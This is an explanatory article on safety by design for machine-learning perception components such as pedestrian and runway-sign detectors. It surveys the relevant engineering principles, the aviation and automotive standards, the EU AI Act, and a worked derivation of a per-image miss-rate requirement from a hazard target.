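# Safety by Design in AI Engineering and the Measurement of Explainability, Traceability and Robustness

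## What safety by design means for a machine-learning component

Safety by design is the practice of removing or limiting hazards through choices in concept and design, before relying on testing, warnings or procedures. Engineers of chemical plants and machinery have worked this way for decades. The practice is harder to follow when part of a system gets its behaviour from data, as the pedestrian detector in a car does, because its developers never write that behaviour down. (Online-safety regulators use the same phrase for something else: building social media and similar services so that they leave less room for abuse.)

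### A camera, a model and a brake

A machine-learning component is one or more trained models with the pre-processing and post-processing they need to work in a larger system. In a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians, for example, a camera behind the windscreen delivers many images a second. Pre-processing software crops and rescales each image, a trained model turns it into a list of boxes with a label and a confidence score for each, and post-processing software merges duplicate boxes and drops those with low scores. The decision logic, often conventional code, then uses the list to determine whether the car is about to hit anything and, if so, applies the brakes. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automated emergency braking as its running example and describes it as a loop of sensing, planning and acting.

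A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some operating conditions. A car that keeps driving while its detector misses whatever is ahead is in such a state. This does no harm on an empty road, but it may kill someone outside a school. Detecting a "ghost", an object that isn't there, is also a hazard because the car may brake hard with a lorry close behind. Rueß and Burton note that wrongful braking can itself cause severe harm. The designer therefore cannot simply lower the score at which a box counts as a pedestrian. That would raise recall, the share of objects really present that the model detects, and so lower the miss rate (one minus recall), but it would also produce more ghosts.

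*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. A detector with a given miss rate therefore carries more risk in a car without an attentive driver than in a car with one. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the values of society at the time. A quantitative safety objective expresses the tolerable level as the highest acceptable probability of a hazardous failure per flight, hour or use. A system is safety-critical when its failure can cause serious harm.

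Pons and Ozkaya (2019), in *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems*, describe AI engineering as building reliable systems from data and software together, using design and analysis to manage the uncertainty that the AI parts introduce.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1974 a bellows failed in temporary pipework at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. About 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapour escaped and exploded, killing 28 people, and would have killed many more had it not been a Saturday, according to the US National Society of Professional Engineers. Until then the industry had controlled such hazards with procedures, interlocks and emergency response. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, asked whether plants needed to hold so much dangerous material. He called his 1977 lecture "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". In *Inherently safer design*,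 Kletz (1996) described the idea as avoiding hazards rather than controlling them.

He asked only that designers make a low inventory one of their aims, not that they ban large ones. Until then, they had mostly accepted whatever the process called for. Dennis Hendershot, writing for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), notes that a process is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, because a change that reduces one hazard also affects others. Sometimes the dangerous property is also the useful one, as with petrol, which has to burn. Learned models have a similar problem. Pons and Ozkaya observe that a model may rely on patterns no human expert can follow, and that its power comes from doing so.

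In machinery safety, Kletz's preference became a sequence of steps. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Protection built into the product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. The EU Machinery Regulation, in the copy on Certifico, requires manufacturers to take the same steps "in the order given".

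In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) identified 24 principles in the safety-engineering literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They argue that these methods make more sense in light of decision theory's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table, and uncertainty, where they are not.

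Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, uses an imaginary ship to show why the distinction matters. According to an analysis, the ship will almost certainly never sink, and lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and no calculation can properly correct for its own mistakes. The argument has no obvious stopping point, since it would also justify a second set of lifeboats, but it does explain why engineers keep reserves and barriers that are unnecessary by their own probability estimates.

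Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied the four principles to learned models. He defines safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. Standard training addresses at most the risk, because it minimises the average error over a sample and assumes that the sample resembles the data the model will receive in use.

| Principle | Example from engineering | Varshney's counterpart in machine learning |
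|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can read; leaving out features with no causal link to the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A bridge that bears twice its greatest expected load | Training against the worst plausible mismatch between data and use |
| Safe fail | A safety valve on a boiler | A "reject option": the model withholds its prediction and a person decides |
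| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Tools that guide non-specialists; code and data open to public audit |

Varshney gives the second row a mathematical form. Let θ stand for whatever the developer does not know about the match between training data and use. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss of a model h under θ, and R₀(θ) the lowest loss any model could have reached had θ been known. The developer looks for the h that minimizes the largest value of R(h, θ) / R₀(θ) over all θ. This corresponds to a safety factor, and using the difference R(h, θ) − R₀(θ) instead gives a safety margin. Both approaches guard against the worst case only among the values of θ included in the analysis.

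The first row fits a camera-based detector badly, because a deep network that works on raw pixels has no short rule to read and no list of named features to prune. *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a restatement of the four strategies from later in 2016, does not count explaining a network after training as inherent safety, because such an explanation is not the rule the model uses to predict. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) treats inherently safe AI as far off and concentrates on safe failure and safety margins. Most hazards from a camera-based detector therefore have to be designed out in the system around the model, for instance by limiting the car's speed.

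Safe failure also needs adjusting. Many classifiers try to fail safely by rejecting inputs close to the boundary between two classes. Varshney warns that distance from the boundary means very little in regions with few or no training examples, so a model can be confidently wrong about inputs it has never seen. He recommends sending rare cases to a person, which works in a hospital but not in a car half a second from a collision. The car needs a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks inputs or outputs during operation and can trigger a safe fallback.

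### Why ordinary software assurance is not enough

An assessor of conventional software can trace a requirement to part of the design, then to lines of code, and then to the tests that exercise the code. The assessor cannot trace a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian at dusk" to particular lines of the detector's code. The code that runs the network performs the same arithmetic on every image, and the detector's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training.

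Training data takes the place of a written specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the specification of each learned component as a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image. Safety therefore depends on the smoothness assumption that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. This is hard to ensure for some learning algorithms.

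The component will also always be wrong on some inputs. Some images are ambiguous because of fog or distance. The training data has gaps, and human annotators misplace or omit bounding boxes. Learning methods favour common cases over rare ones, which is dangerous when errors on the rare cases can kill people. They also pick up accidental correlations. The National Academies mention a classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Distribution shift, a difference between the data used in development and the data met in operation, causes further errors. Programmers can usually fix a bug in ordinary code locally, but retraining a model to fix one error can alter its output anywhere. Pons and Ozkaya list "changing anything changes everything" as a principle of such systems.

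According to Rueß and Burton, engineers used to assure safety-critical electronics by tracing how hardware failures and design faults spread through a system and cause a dangerous action. But a detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part is working. Rueß and Burton write the requirement on emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the safety envelope, a set of known states of the car and its surroundings. Braking from any state in S must leave the car in S. One could try to prove this for a given S, but the car relies on the learned component to work out from its sensors which state it is in.

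Their conclusion that traditional safety engineering does not apply to learning systems that act with growing autonomy in open environments seems too sweeping. Traditional methods still apply to the brakes in the example, and engineers can still review the code of conventional decision logic. Pons and Ozkaya argue that only what the model infers from data lacks a specification, and that people can state in advance what they expect of the whole system. The National Academies likewise propose adapting the established engineering process, although they find that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. What tests measure becomes more important when verification has to rely on them, as the National Academies say it does where formal proof does not scale to large networks.

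### Three criteria, one of them with two meanings

Kees, Köster and Hallerbach, in *Safety-by-Design for Deep Learning Methods at the Example of Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 poster from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), give a short statement of the programme. Engineers, they write, often attend so closely to what stakeholders ask for that safety takes a back seat, and they want to consider it from the concept phase on. They name three trade-offs:

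- Larger networks can fit their task more accurately and are harder to explain.
- Different errors deserve different penalties in training. Judging another vehicle to be farther away than it is has quite different consequences from judging it to be nearer.
- Normalising images, for example to one colour scale or viewing angle, can make a network more robust but throws information away.

The poster sets goals and reports no experiments. The second trade-off is the easiest to act on, because a developer can write the unequal penalties into the training objective. The other two trade-offs require measurements of explainability and robustness, which are harder to obtain.

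Robustness is how well the component keeps its required performance when its inputs vary or are disturbed. A detector that misses the same cyclist in sunshine and in fog is stable but not robust, because it falls short of the required performance in both conditions. The operational design domain sets the necessary limits on this variation by stating the conditions in which the component is meant to work, such as weather, light, speed and type of road.

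Explainability is the degree to which a given person can get a correct and usable explanation of why the component gave an output. It depends on the person because a developer looking for a flaw and a clinician deciding on a treatment need different explanations. Explainability includes faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model used to reach its output. A user's satisfaction with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful.

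In engineering, traceability is how far records can link each requirement, dataset, model version, test and output to what it came from and what depends on it. People also use the word for reconstructing how a single decision was made. DLR uses it this way on its research page *Safe AI-Methods*, where it raises the question of how to guarantee the "robustness and traceability of AI-based decisions". The Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) has separate requirements for the two. Control systems must allow interventions and uploaded safety software versions to be logged, with the log available for five years. Machinery with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also allow data on its safety-related decision-making to be recorded and kept for one year.

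Some of the confusion may come from translating German. "Traceability" can translate both *Rückverfolgbarkeit*, which means following a thing back to its source, and *Nachvollziehbarkeit*, which means being able to follow how a result came about. This would explain DLR's phrasing, though it is a conjecture. Translation cannot explain all of the confusion, because Pons and Ozkaya, writing in Pittsburgh, also complain that analysts cannot always "trace" which features led to a prediction.

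After a pedestrian accident, an investigator with good records can find the exact model version, run it on the stored image and reproduce the detection error, but cannot learn from the records why the model missed the pedestrian. Finding the reason is a matter of explainability, so the term "traceability" is best kept for the records.

### What makes a criterion measurable

Pons and Ozkaya hold that a quality attribute should be quantifiable on a defined and practical scale. The Machinery Regulation treats the vibration of hand-held machines this way. The manufacturer must state defined vibration values in metres per second squared, their uncertainty, the operating conditions during measurement and the method used. Describing a tool only as "low vibration" would not meet this requirement, and describing a machine-learning component as "robust to bad weather" is about as imprecise.

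A usable measure needs a defined property, such as the miss rate for pedestrians between 20 and 40 metres away, at dusk, in rain. It also needs a procedure that others can repeat, including how the test images were chosen and what counts as a detection, and a result reported with its uncertainty. If a detector misses 12 of 1,000 such pedestrians, the miss rate is 1.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.1 per cent. This interval assumes that the 1,000 are independent draws from the conditions in question. If 1,000 frames showed the same thirty people, a miss rate of 1.2 per cent would be much less certain.

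Next, the threshold must be justified by the quantitative safety objective and by what the rest of the system does when the model fails. Choosing one per cent because it is a round number is not a justification. The test just described also could not show whether the model meets a one per cent limit, because the interval includes values above and below it.

The remaining condition, and the one developers most easily forget, is evidence that a better score means a safer system. Two pedestrian detectors could each miss a pedestrian in 1.2 per cent of frames. The first drops single frames at random, and the decision logic fills in the gaps. The second never detects people who are pushing a bicycle, so the vehicle could hit one of them even though the two detectors have the same score. The problem is worse for explainability and traceability scores, because users may rate an unfaithful explanation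 highly, and a complete set of links may lead back to a badly labelled dataset.

Some of this evidence cannot be gathered before the system enters service. The National Academies point out that a test of how well a component recognises novel inputs assumes that the novel inputs known today are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It has to state this assumption about novel inputs next to the test result that depends on it.

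## Choosing a development process and finding the rules that apply

A team building a runway-sign detector for an airliner and a team building a pedestrian detector for a car have much the same technical problem, but different authorities will read their safety cases. Both teams need to find out early which rules apply to them and choose a process that those authorities will accept. Changing the process later is difficult because some of the evidence, such as a record of where each training image came from, is hard to reconstruct.

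Laws bind anyone who wants to put the product on the market. Standards are mostly voluntary, but an authority may accept compliance with one as evidence that a product meets the law, and car makers write standards into their supplier contracts. Regulators also publish guidance, which has no legal force, but applicants can learn from it what the regulator is likely to ask.

### The V-shaped process

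Engineers usually draw the conventional process as a V. Down the left side, they break the requirements for the whole system into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. At the bottom, they build the parts. Up the right side, they test each level against the requirements they wrote for it on the way down.

Suppose an aircraft has to warn its crew before it taxis onto a runway without clearance. The engineers first work out what could happen if the warning fails or sounds for no reason. The severity of the outcome determines a development assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more evidence they must produce. They then divide the function between camera, software and cockpit display, write requirements for each, and turn these into a design and then code. Testing follows the reverse order.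 They test the code against its design, then the assembled software against the software requirements, and then the installed system against its original purpose.

Aviation has separate development standards for systems (ARP4754), software (DO-178) and electronic hardware (DO-254). SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, run a joint committee on AI (SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114). The committee's slides for a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), place the break in traceability in the low-level design, which comes from training rather than from an engineer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

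Only the lower part of the V is affected. The team can still write a requirement such as "detect the sign at 60 metres in rain" and test whether the component meets it. But it lacks the chain of design decisions in between, which in ordinary software would show an assessor why the test result should hold for untested cases.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA replaces that chain with learning assurance. The master's thesis *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) calls it EASA's equivalent of the development assurance used for conventional software. Learning assurance uses evidence about the data and the training in place of traceable code. EASA draws the process as a W, in which one V covers data and training and the other covers putting the trained model onto the aircraft's hardware. The steps for the runway-sign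 detector are as follows.

1. The team derives the component's requirements from those of the warning system and defines its operational design domain: which signs, at what distances, in what light and weather. The product is a set of requirements that later steps can test.
2. The team collects and labels images, checks that they cover the domain and represent it fairly, and splits them into training, validation and test sets. The product is three separate datasets, with a record of where the images and labels came from.
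3. Before training, the team chooses the type of network, the learning algorithm, the error to minimise and the metrics. The product is a plan that makes later departures visible.
4. The team trains candidate models and compares them on the validation set. The product is a trained model.
5. The team measures this model on the test set, which it has kept out of training, and checks how much small disturbances change the output. The product is a test report or, if the results are poor, a return to the data or the plan.
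6. The team converts the trained model into an inference model, the version that will run on board. It may round the weights from 32 bits to 8, for example, and compile the network for a particular processor. The product is an executable model with a description of every change.
7. The team repeats the measurements on the target hardware and integrates the model with the rest of the component. The product is evidence that the required performance survived the conversion.
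8. Someone independent checks that the team handled the data and the training as planned. The product is a second opinion on the evidence that replaces readable code.
9. The team tests the finished component against the requirements from step 1 and returns it to the conventional process for system testing.

Step 7 is easy to skip but matters a good deal for measurement. If the detector reports only signs with a confidence score above 0.5, a sign that scored 0.51 on the developers' workstation may score 0.49 after rounding and go unreported. An assessor who receives a robustness figure should therefore ask whether it describes the model before or after rounding.

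The team may also have to qualify its software tools. Suppose an AI-based tool draws the boxes around the signs in the test images. Under the principle in EASA's conference paper, the tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If the team relies on unchecked boxes in safety-related work, it has to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

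The W does not fully close the gap that made it necessary. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay that summarises the opening chapters of EASA's newest concept paper, EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. An investigator can establish that an input lay within those conditions, and therefore that the team claimed to have covered it. This helps decide who is responsible for an error, but it doesn't explain why the error occurred.

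### Aviation rules in October 2026

No binding EASA rules written specifically for machine learning are in force yet. EASA has worked towards them in stages, publishing a first concept paper in December 2021 and Issue 02 in March 2024. EASA states that Issue 02 is not definitive or detailed guidance. Its annexes apply the objectives, in part, to real projects such as Daedalean's visual landing system and Boeing's automatic taxiing system.

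A formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second proposal is to adapt them to individual areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them.

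EASA's rules depend partly on the relationship between the system and its user. A detector that points out a sign to the pilot is at Level 1, assistance. If it also stops the aircraft automatically while the pilot supervises, it is at Level 2, cooperation. Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). According to the unsigned essay, Proposed Issue 03 also introduces a "net safety benefit", which could lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Manufacturers will probably welcome this, but assessors should be wary, because a lower level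 would reduce the same kind of evidence needed to demonstrate the benefit.

The industry standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), is late. The SAE and EUROCAE committee received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025 and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and 30 June 2027 for the supporting information and worked use cases. The draft introduces the "ML constituent", one or more models with the data processing they need, which the team treats as a single unit for assurance. This is nearly the same as a machine-learning component.

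Both the proposal and the draft standard limit what a team may attempt. *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation-training press article from Halldale, quotes EASA as saying that its proposal caps the criticality of AI systems for now and rules out learning in service. The draft standard covers only supervised learning completed before deployment, and only up to DAL C, the level for failures classed as major. If missing a runway sign could by itself lead to a collision, the detector falls outside the draft. The team has to change the design, for example by adding an independent system based on position data and a map. Under ARP4754, a part may have a lower level than the whole function if another, independent part meets the full level. The limit on the model therefore leads the team to build safety into the design before it trains anything.

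An applicant who cannot wait for the final texts can still get a project approved. EASA writes special conditions for designs that its existing specifications do not cover, and these bind the applicant concerned. EASA reports that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through such conditions. The sensible course in late 2026 is to follow the W-shaped process, use the draft standard for detail, and agree the conditions with EASA before collecting data.

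### The automotive route

Three of the published standards available to car makers apply to the pedestrian detector, and each addresses a different way the car can become dangerous.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, such as a faulty memory chip that corrupts some of the detector's weights. The team rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the driver or others could prevent it. These ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard then follows the V-model for system, hardware and software development. A team needs it whenever a car contains safety-related electronics, whether or not any part is learned.

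A system can be unsafe even when every part works, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera. Rueß and Burton were thinking of such failures when they found fault tracing insufficient. ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers functions that are not good enough for the situation, as well as foreseeable misuse. The team sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or harmless. Analysis and testing should reveal unknown hazardous scenarios, and design changes should make the known ones less dangerous. The low sun is a "triggering condition", and the team might respond by adding radar or by reducing speed when the camera is dazzled. A team should add ISO 21448 as soon as a function depends on sensing and interpreting the surroundings, even if engineers wrote all its code by hand.

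A detector may also miss wheelchair users because the training set contains hardly any. ISO 21448 would count this as an insufficiency, but it offers comparatively little guidance on preventing it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills this gap by describing how to derive safety requirements for an AI element, specify and check datasets, analyse the causes of errors, build a safety argument, and monitor the element after release. It is a publicly available specification, a form ISO uses for urgent texts that have not gone through the full procedure for an international standard. A team whose vehicle has a trained element in a safety-related function should use it together with the other two.

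Researchers in Germany are still studying how well the three standards fit together in practice. DLR's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a three-year, €34.5 million project in which 24 partners use a pedestrian detector to develop one method covering all three. The partners test it in three stages, from static scenes to complex traffic.

Teams in other industries have fewer texts to choose from. ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, in 2024 and were still drafting its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in 2025. The successor is meant to turn the report's discussion into requirements, so a maker of industrial robots should check its status in the ISO catalogue before relying on it. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe, is not specific to any industry. ISO/IEC 24029 covers only the robustness of neural networks,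 and ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers only explainability.

### The EU AI Act and the sector laws

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems correspond closely to traceability, explainability and robustness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor operation. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for those who deploy it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that may reduce it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It describes robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which the provider may achieve with backups or fail-safe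 plans. It covers attacks through manipulated training data or inputs under cybersecurity.

In Article 12, "traceability" refers to how the system functions in use. The article does not by itself oblige anyone to link a requirement to a dataset or model version. The technical documentation that the Act requires under another article partly covers these links.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as safety components in road traffic management. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need approval under other EU laws, such as a lift camera that stops the doors from closing on people.

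Most aircraft and cars are not directly subject to these duties. Article 2 of the Act exempts products covered by certain older laws, including those on civil aviation and vehicle approval, from nearly all of its provisions. In these sectors a specialised authority already examines the design before the product can be sold, and EU legislators did not want a parallel procedure for the AI inside it. Articles 107 to 109 instead amend the sector laws so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules under them. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. The content of Articles 12, 13 and 15 will therefore reach the runway-sign detector through EASA's specifications, on EASA's timetable, and the pedestrian detector through vehicle approval.

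Harmonised standards matter mainly to makers of products like the lift camera. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request. A provider who follows one gains a legal presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, but only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. One of the most advanced drafts, prEN 18286 on quality management, went out for public comment that October. The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

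### What the texts require

| Text and status | Robustness | Explainability | Traceability | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (guidance, 2024) | Tests of both the trained and the inference model | Separate objectives for users and for developers and investigators | Records of requirements, data and model versions | None; the applicant proposes values |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | Objectives that scale with the effect on safety | Human factors outside the first issue | Requirements passed from the system to the ML constituent | None for the model; use capped at DAL C |
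| ISO 26262 (published) | Against faults in hardware and software | None for models | Links from safety goals to design and tests | For random hardware failures only |
| ISO 21448 (published) | Against triggering conditions such as glare | None for models, though misunderstanding by users counts as a cause of harm | Links between scenarios, weaknesses and tests | None; the developer sets acceptance criteria |
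| ISO/PAS 8800 (published) | A property to specify and test where safety needs it | A property to consider where it supports the safety argument | Links that include datasets and their requirements | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 13 and 15 (in force, duties postponed) | An "appropriate" level | Output that deployers can interpret | Automatic logs of events | None |

The texts differ most on how much explainability is necessary. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-related use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude any deep network that works on raw pixels. EASA writes only that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. A pilot with seconds to act can use a marked sign and a warning that the camera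 is dazzled, but not an account of the network's inner workings. EASA's position is more workable, although it leaves the applicant to define what is suitable.

### Why the texts set no pass mark for the model

A developer can follow every step in these documents and still not know whether a miss rate of 1.2 per cent is low enough. According to EASA's statement in Halldale's article, organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators themselves. An applicant may therefore be tempted to choose an indicator and a limit that the model already meets. Werner also found that EASA prescribes properties for the description of operating conditions but gives no format or method for writing one, so he borrowed a table structure from ISO 34503, a standard for automated road vehicles. The description he produced for a collision-avoidance system was more detailed than earlier ones for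 the same use.

EASA's main argument for leaving values open is proportionality. It argues in its conference paper that assurance effort should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. The risk from a given miss rate depends on who else can still prevent the harm, so any single limit would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. The field is also immature, and EASA says in Issue 02 that it will complete its means of compliance with results from research, certification projects and industry standards.

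This is a good reason not to set one miss rate for all detectors, but it doesn't justify leaving out numbers, and regulators set them for whole systems. Under EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition should have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. ISO 26262 sets a target below one in a hundred million per hour for dangerous random hardware failures at ASIL D. UN Regulation No. 152, on emergency braking, limits the speed at which a test car may still hit a pedestrian dummy, and the manufacturer may meet the limit with any combination of camera, radar, model and brakes.

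The SAE International and EUROCAE slides equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". They leave the thresholds to system-level requirements, so the applicant has to calculate what the system's target implies for the model. Applicants who do this after seeing the test results can adjust the assumptions until the model passes. An assessor should therefore ask when the applicant fixed each threshold, as well as how it was derived.

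## Turning a hazard into a numerical requirement on the model

To set a threshold for a model, an applicant needs a calculation that starts from harm to people and ends with something that can be counted in a test. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an example, small enough to check by hand, for an aircraft emergency braking system. Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, believes the paper is the first to do this systematically and describes the method as an initial one.

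### The hazard and its severity

While an aircraft taxis, the system looks for No Entry signs, which mark places the aircraft must not enter, such as a taxiway for traffic in the other direction. A forward-facing camera sends video to pre-processing software, which turns it into a sequence of images. For each image, a deep network reports whether it has found a sign. Post-processing software collects a run of these reports and decides whether to confirm the sign. If it does, the braking controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The controller can also brake the aircraft automatically, but Pai analyses only the alert.

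The safety work starts with a functional hazard assessment. As *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) describes, engineers list what each part of the aircraft does, from the whole aircraft down to its subsystems. They then grade the worst credible outcome of each failure. The braking system's alert is an extra protection in case the crew are distracted, since the pilot has to look out for signs anyway. The assessment therefore grades a missing or false alert as minor, meaning that it slightly reduces the safety margin or slightly increases workload. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a failure of that severity a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour.

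The same kind of detector can need a much stricter target in another role. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three uses of a sign detector. The paper assigns assurance level D, the level for minor failures, to a detector that only shows signs to the pilot. It assigns level C if the detector triggers a warning or automatic braking when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance, and level B or A if the detector guides an aircraft that taxis by itself.

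### Dividing the target with a fault tree

The textbook chapter *Safety* describes two ways to look for the causes of a hazard. In a forward analysis, engineers start with a mistake in one component and consider which hazards might follow. In a backward analysis, they start with the hazard and look for what could have caused it. Neither method guarantees that they will find every cause.

A fault tree works backward from a hazard to its causes. Engineers put the hazard at the top, write the events that could cause it underneath, and connect them with gates. Any one event under an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, so the probabilities of rare events roughly add up. Under an AND gate, all the events have to happen, and their probabilities multiply if the events are independent. Engineers can enter known failure rates at the bottom to check the total for the hazard, or start from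 the permitted total and divide it among the branches.

The top event in Pai's tree is a malfunction of the alert, which may sound when there is no sign or stay silent when there is one. Possible causes include a malfunction of the cockpit warning system, random hardware failures and a wrong output from the machine-learning component. Pai corrects an earlier tree for the same system, from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. That tree treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, but the alert can also be missing when all the equipment works and the network fails to detect the sign.

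Giving a learned component a failure probability at all is a departure from normal practice. Aviation fault trees leave out errors in conventional software, because the standards ask for a more rigorous development process instead of a failure rate. A trained network that no longer learns isn't random either, since the same image always produces the same output. Pai's justification is that the images arrive with certain frequencies. Let Pr(x) be how often image x turns up in service, and let 1(x) equal 1 if the network gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The probability of failure is then

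P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x), summed over all possible images.

Butler and Finelli reasoned the same way about ordinary programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They wrote that software is either correct or incorrect, but its errors appear at random because it receives random inputs from its surroundings. A failure probability therefore describes a network in a particular operational design domain, and the same network will have a different failure probability at a foggier airport.

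An average flight lasts four hours, so one alert failure in 1,000 hours is equivalent to a probability of 4 in 1,000 per flight. The fault tree allows a tenth of that, 4 in 10,000, for signs the component misses. The average flight meets two No Entry signs, so the limit for each sign is 2 in 10,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, which is consistent if the aircraft meets one sign on its way to the runway and another on its way back. The resulting safety requirement is that, when the aircraft approaches a No Entry sign, the component's probability of failing to confirm it is below 0.0002.

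### From one sign to twelve images

The network has 12 attempts to detect each sign, so it doesn't have to meet this limit on single images, which would mean missing no more than one in 5,000. Pai takes the figure of 12 from the 2024 paper without repeating the derivation, but the other figures Pai lists show roughly where it comes from. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. It covers 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The detector has to find the sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres to confirm it. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at ten a second.

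The post-processing software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The component therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more. Suppose that the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, and that its result on one image has no bearing on the next. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

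C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are missed. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 in 100,000. The terms for 8 to 12 misses together add only 0.3 in 100,000, so the component misses about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the target limit. If p rises to 0.124, the sum reaches that limit of 2 in 10,000.

The number of detections required for confirmation matters as much as the quality of the network:

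| Detections required out of 12 | Signs missed if p = 0.1 | Highest p that meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 in 100,000 | about 0.173 |
| 6 | 5 in 100,000 | about 0.124 |
| 7 | 54 in 100,000 | about 0.083 |

Pai reads a range of about 0.087 to 0.177 for p from a graph, which is slightly looser than the exact solutions in the table. At p = 0.1, the strictest rule that still meets the target requires 6 detections. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, equivalent to a recall of at least 0.9.

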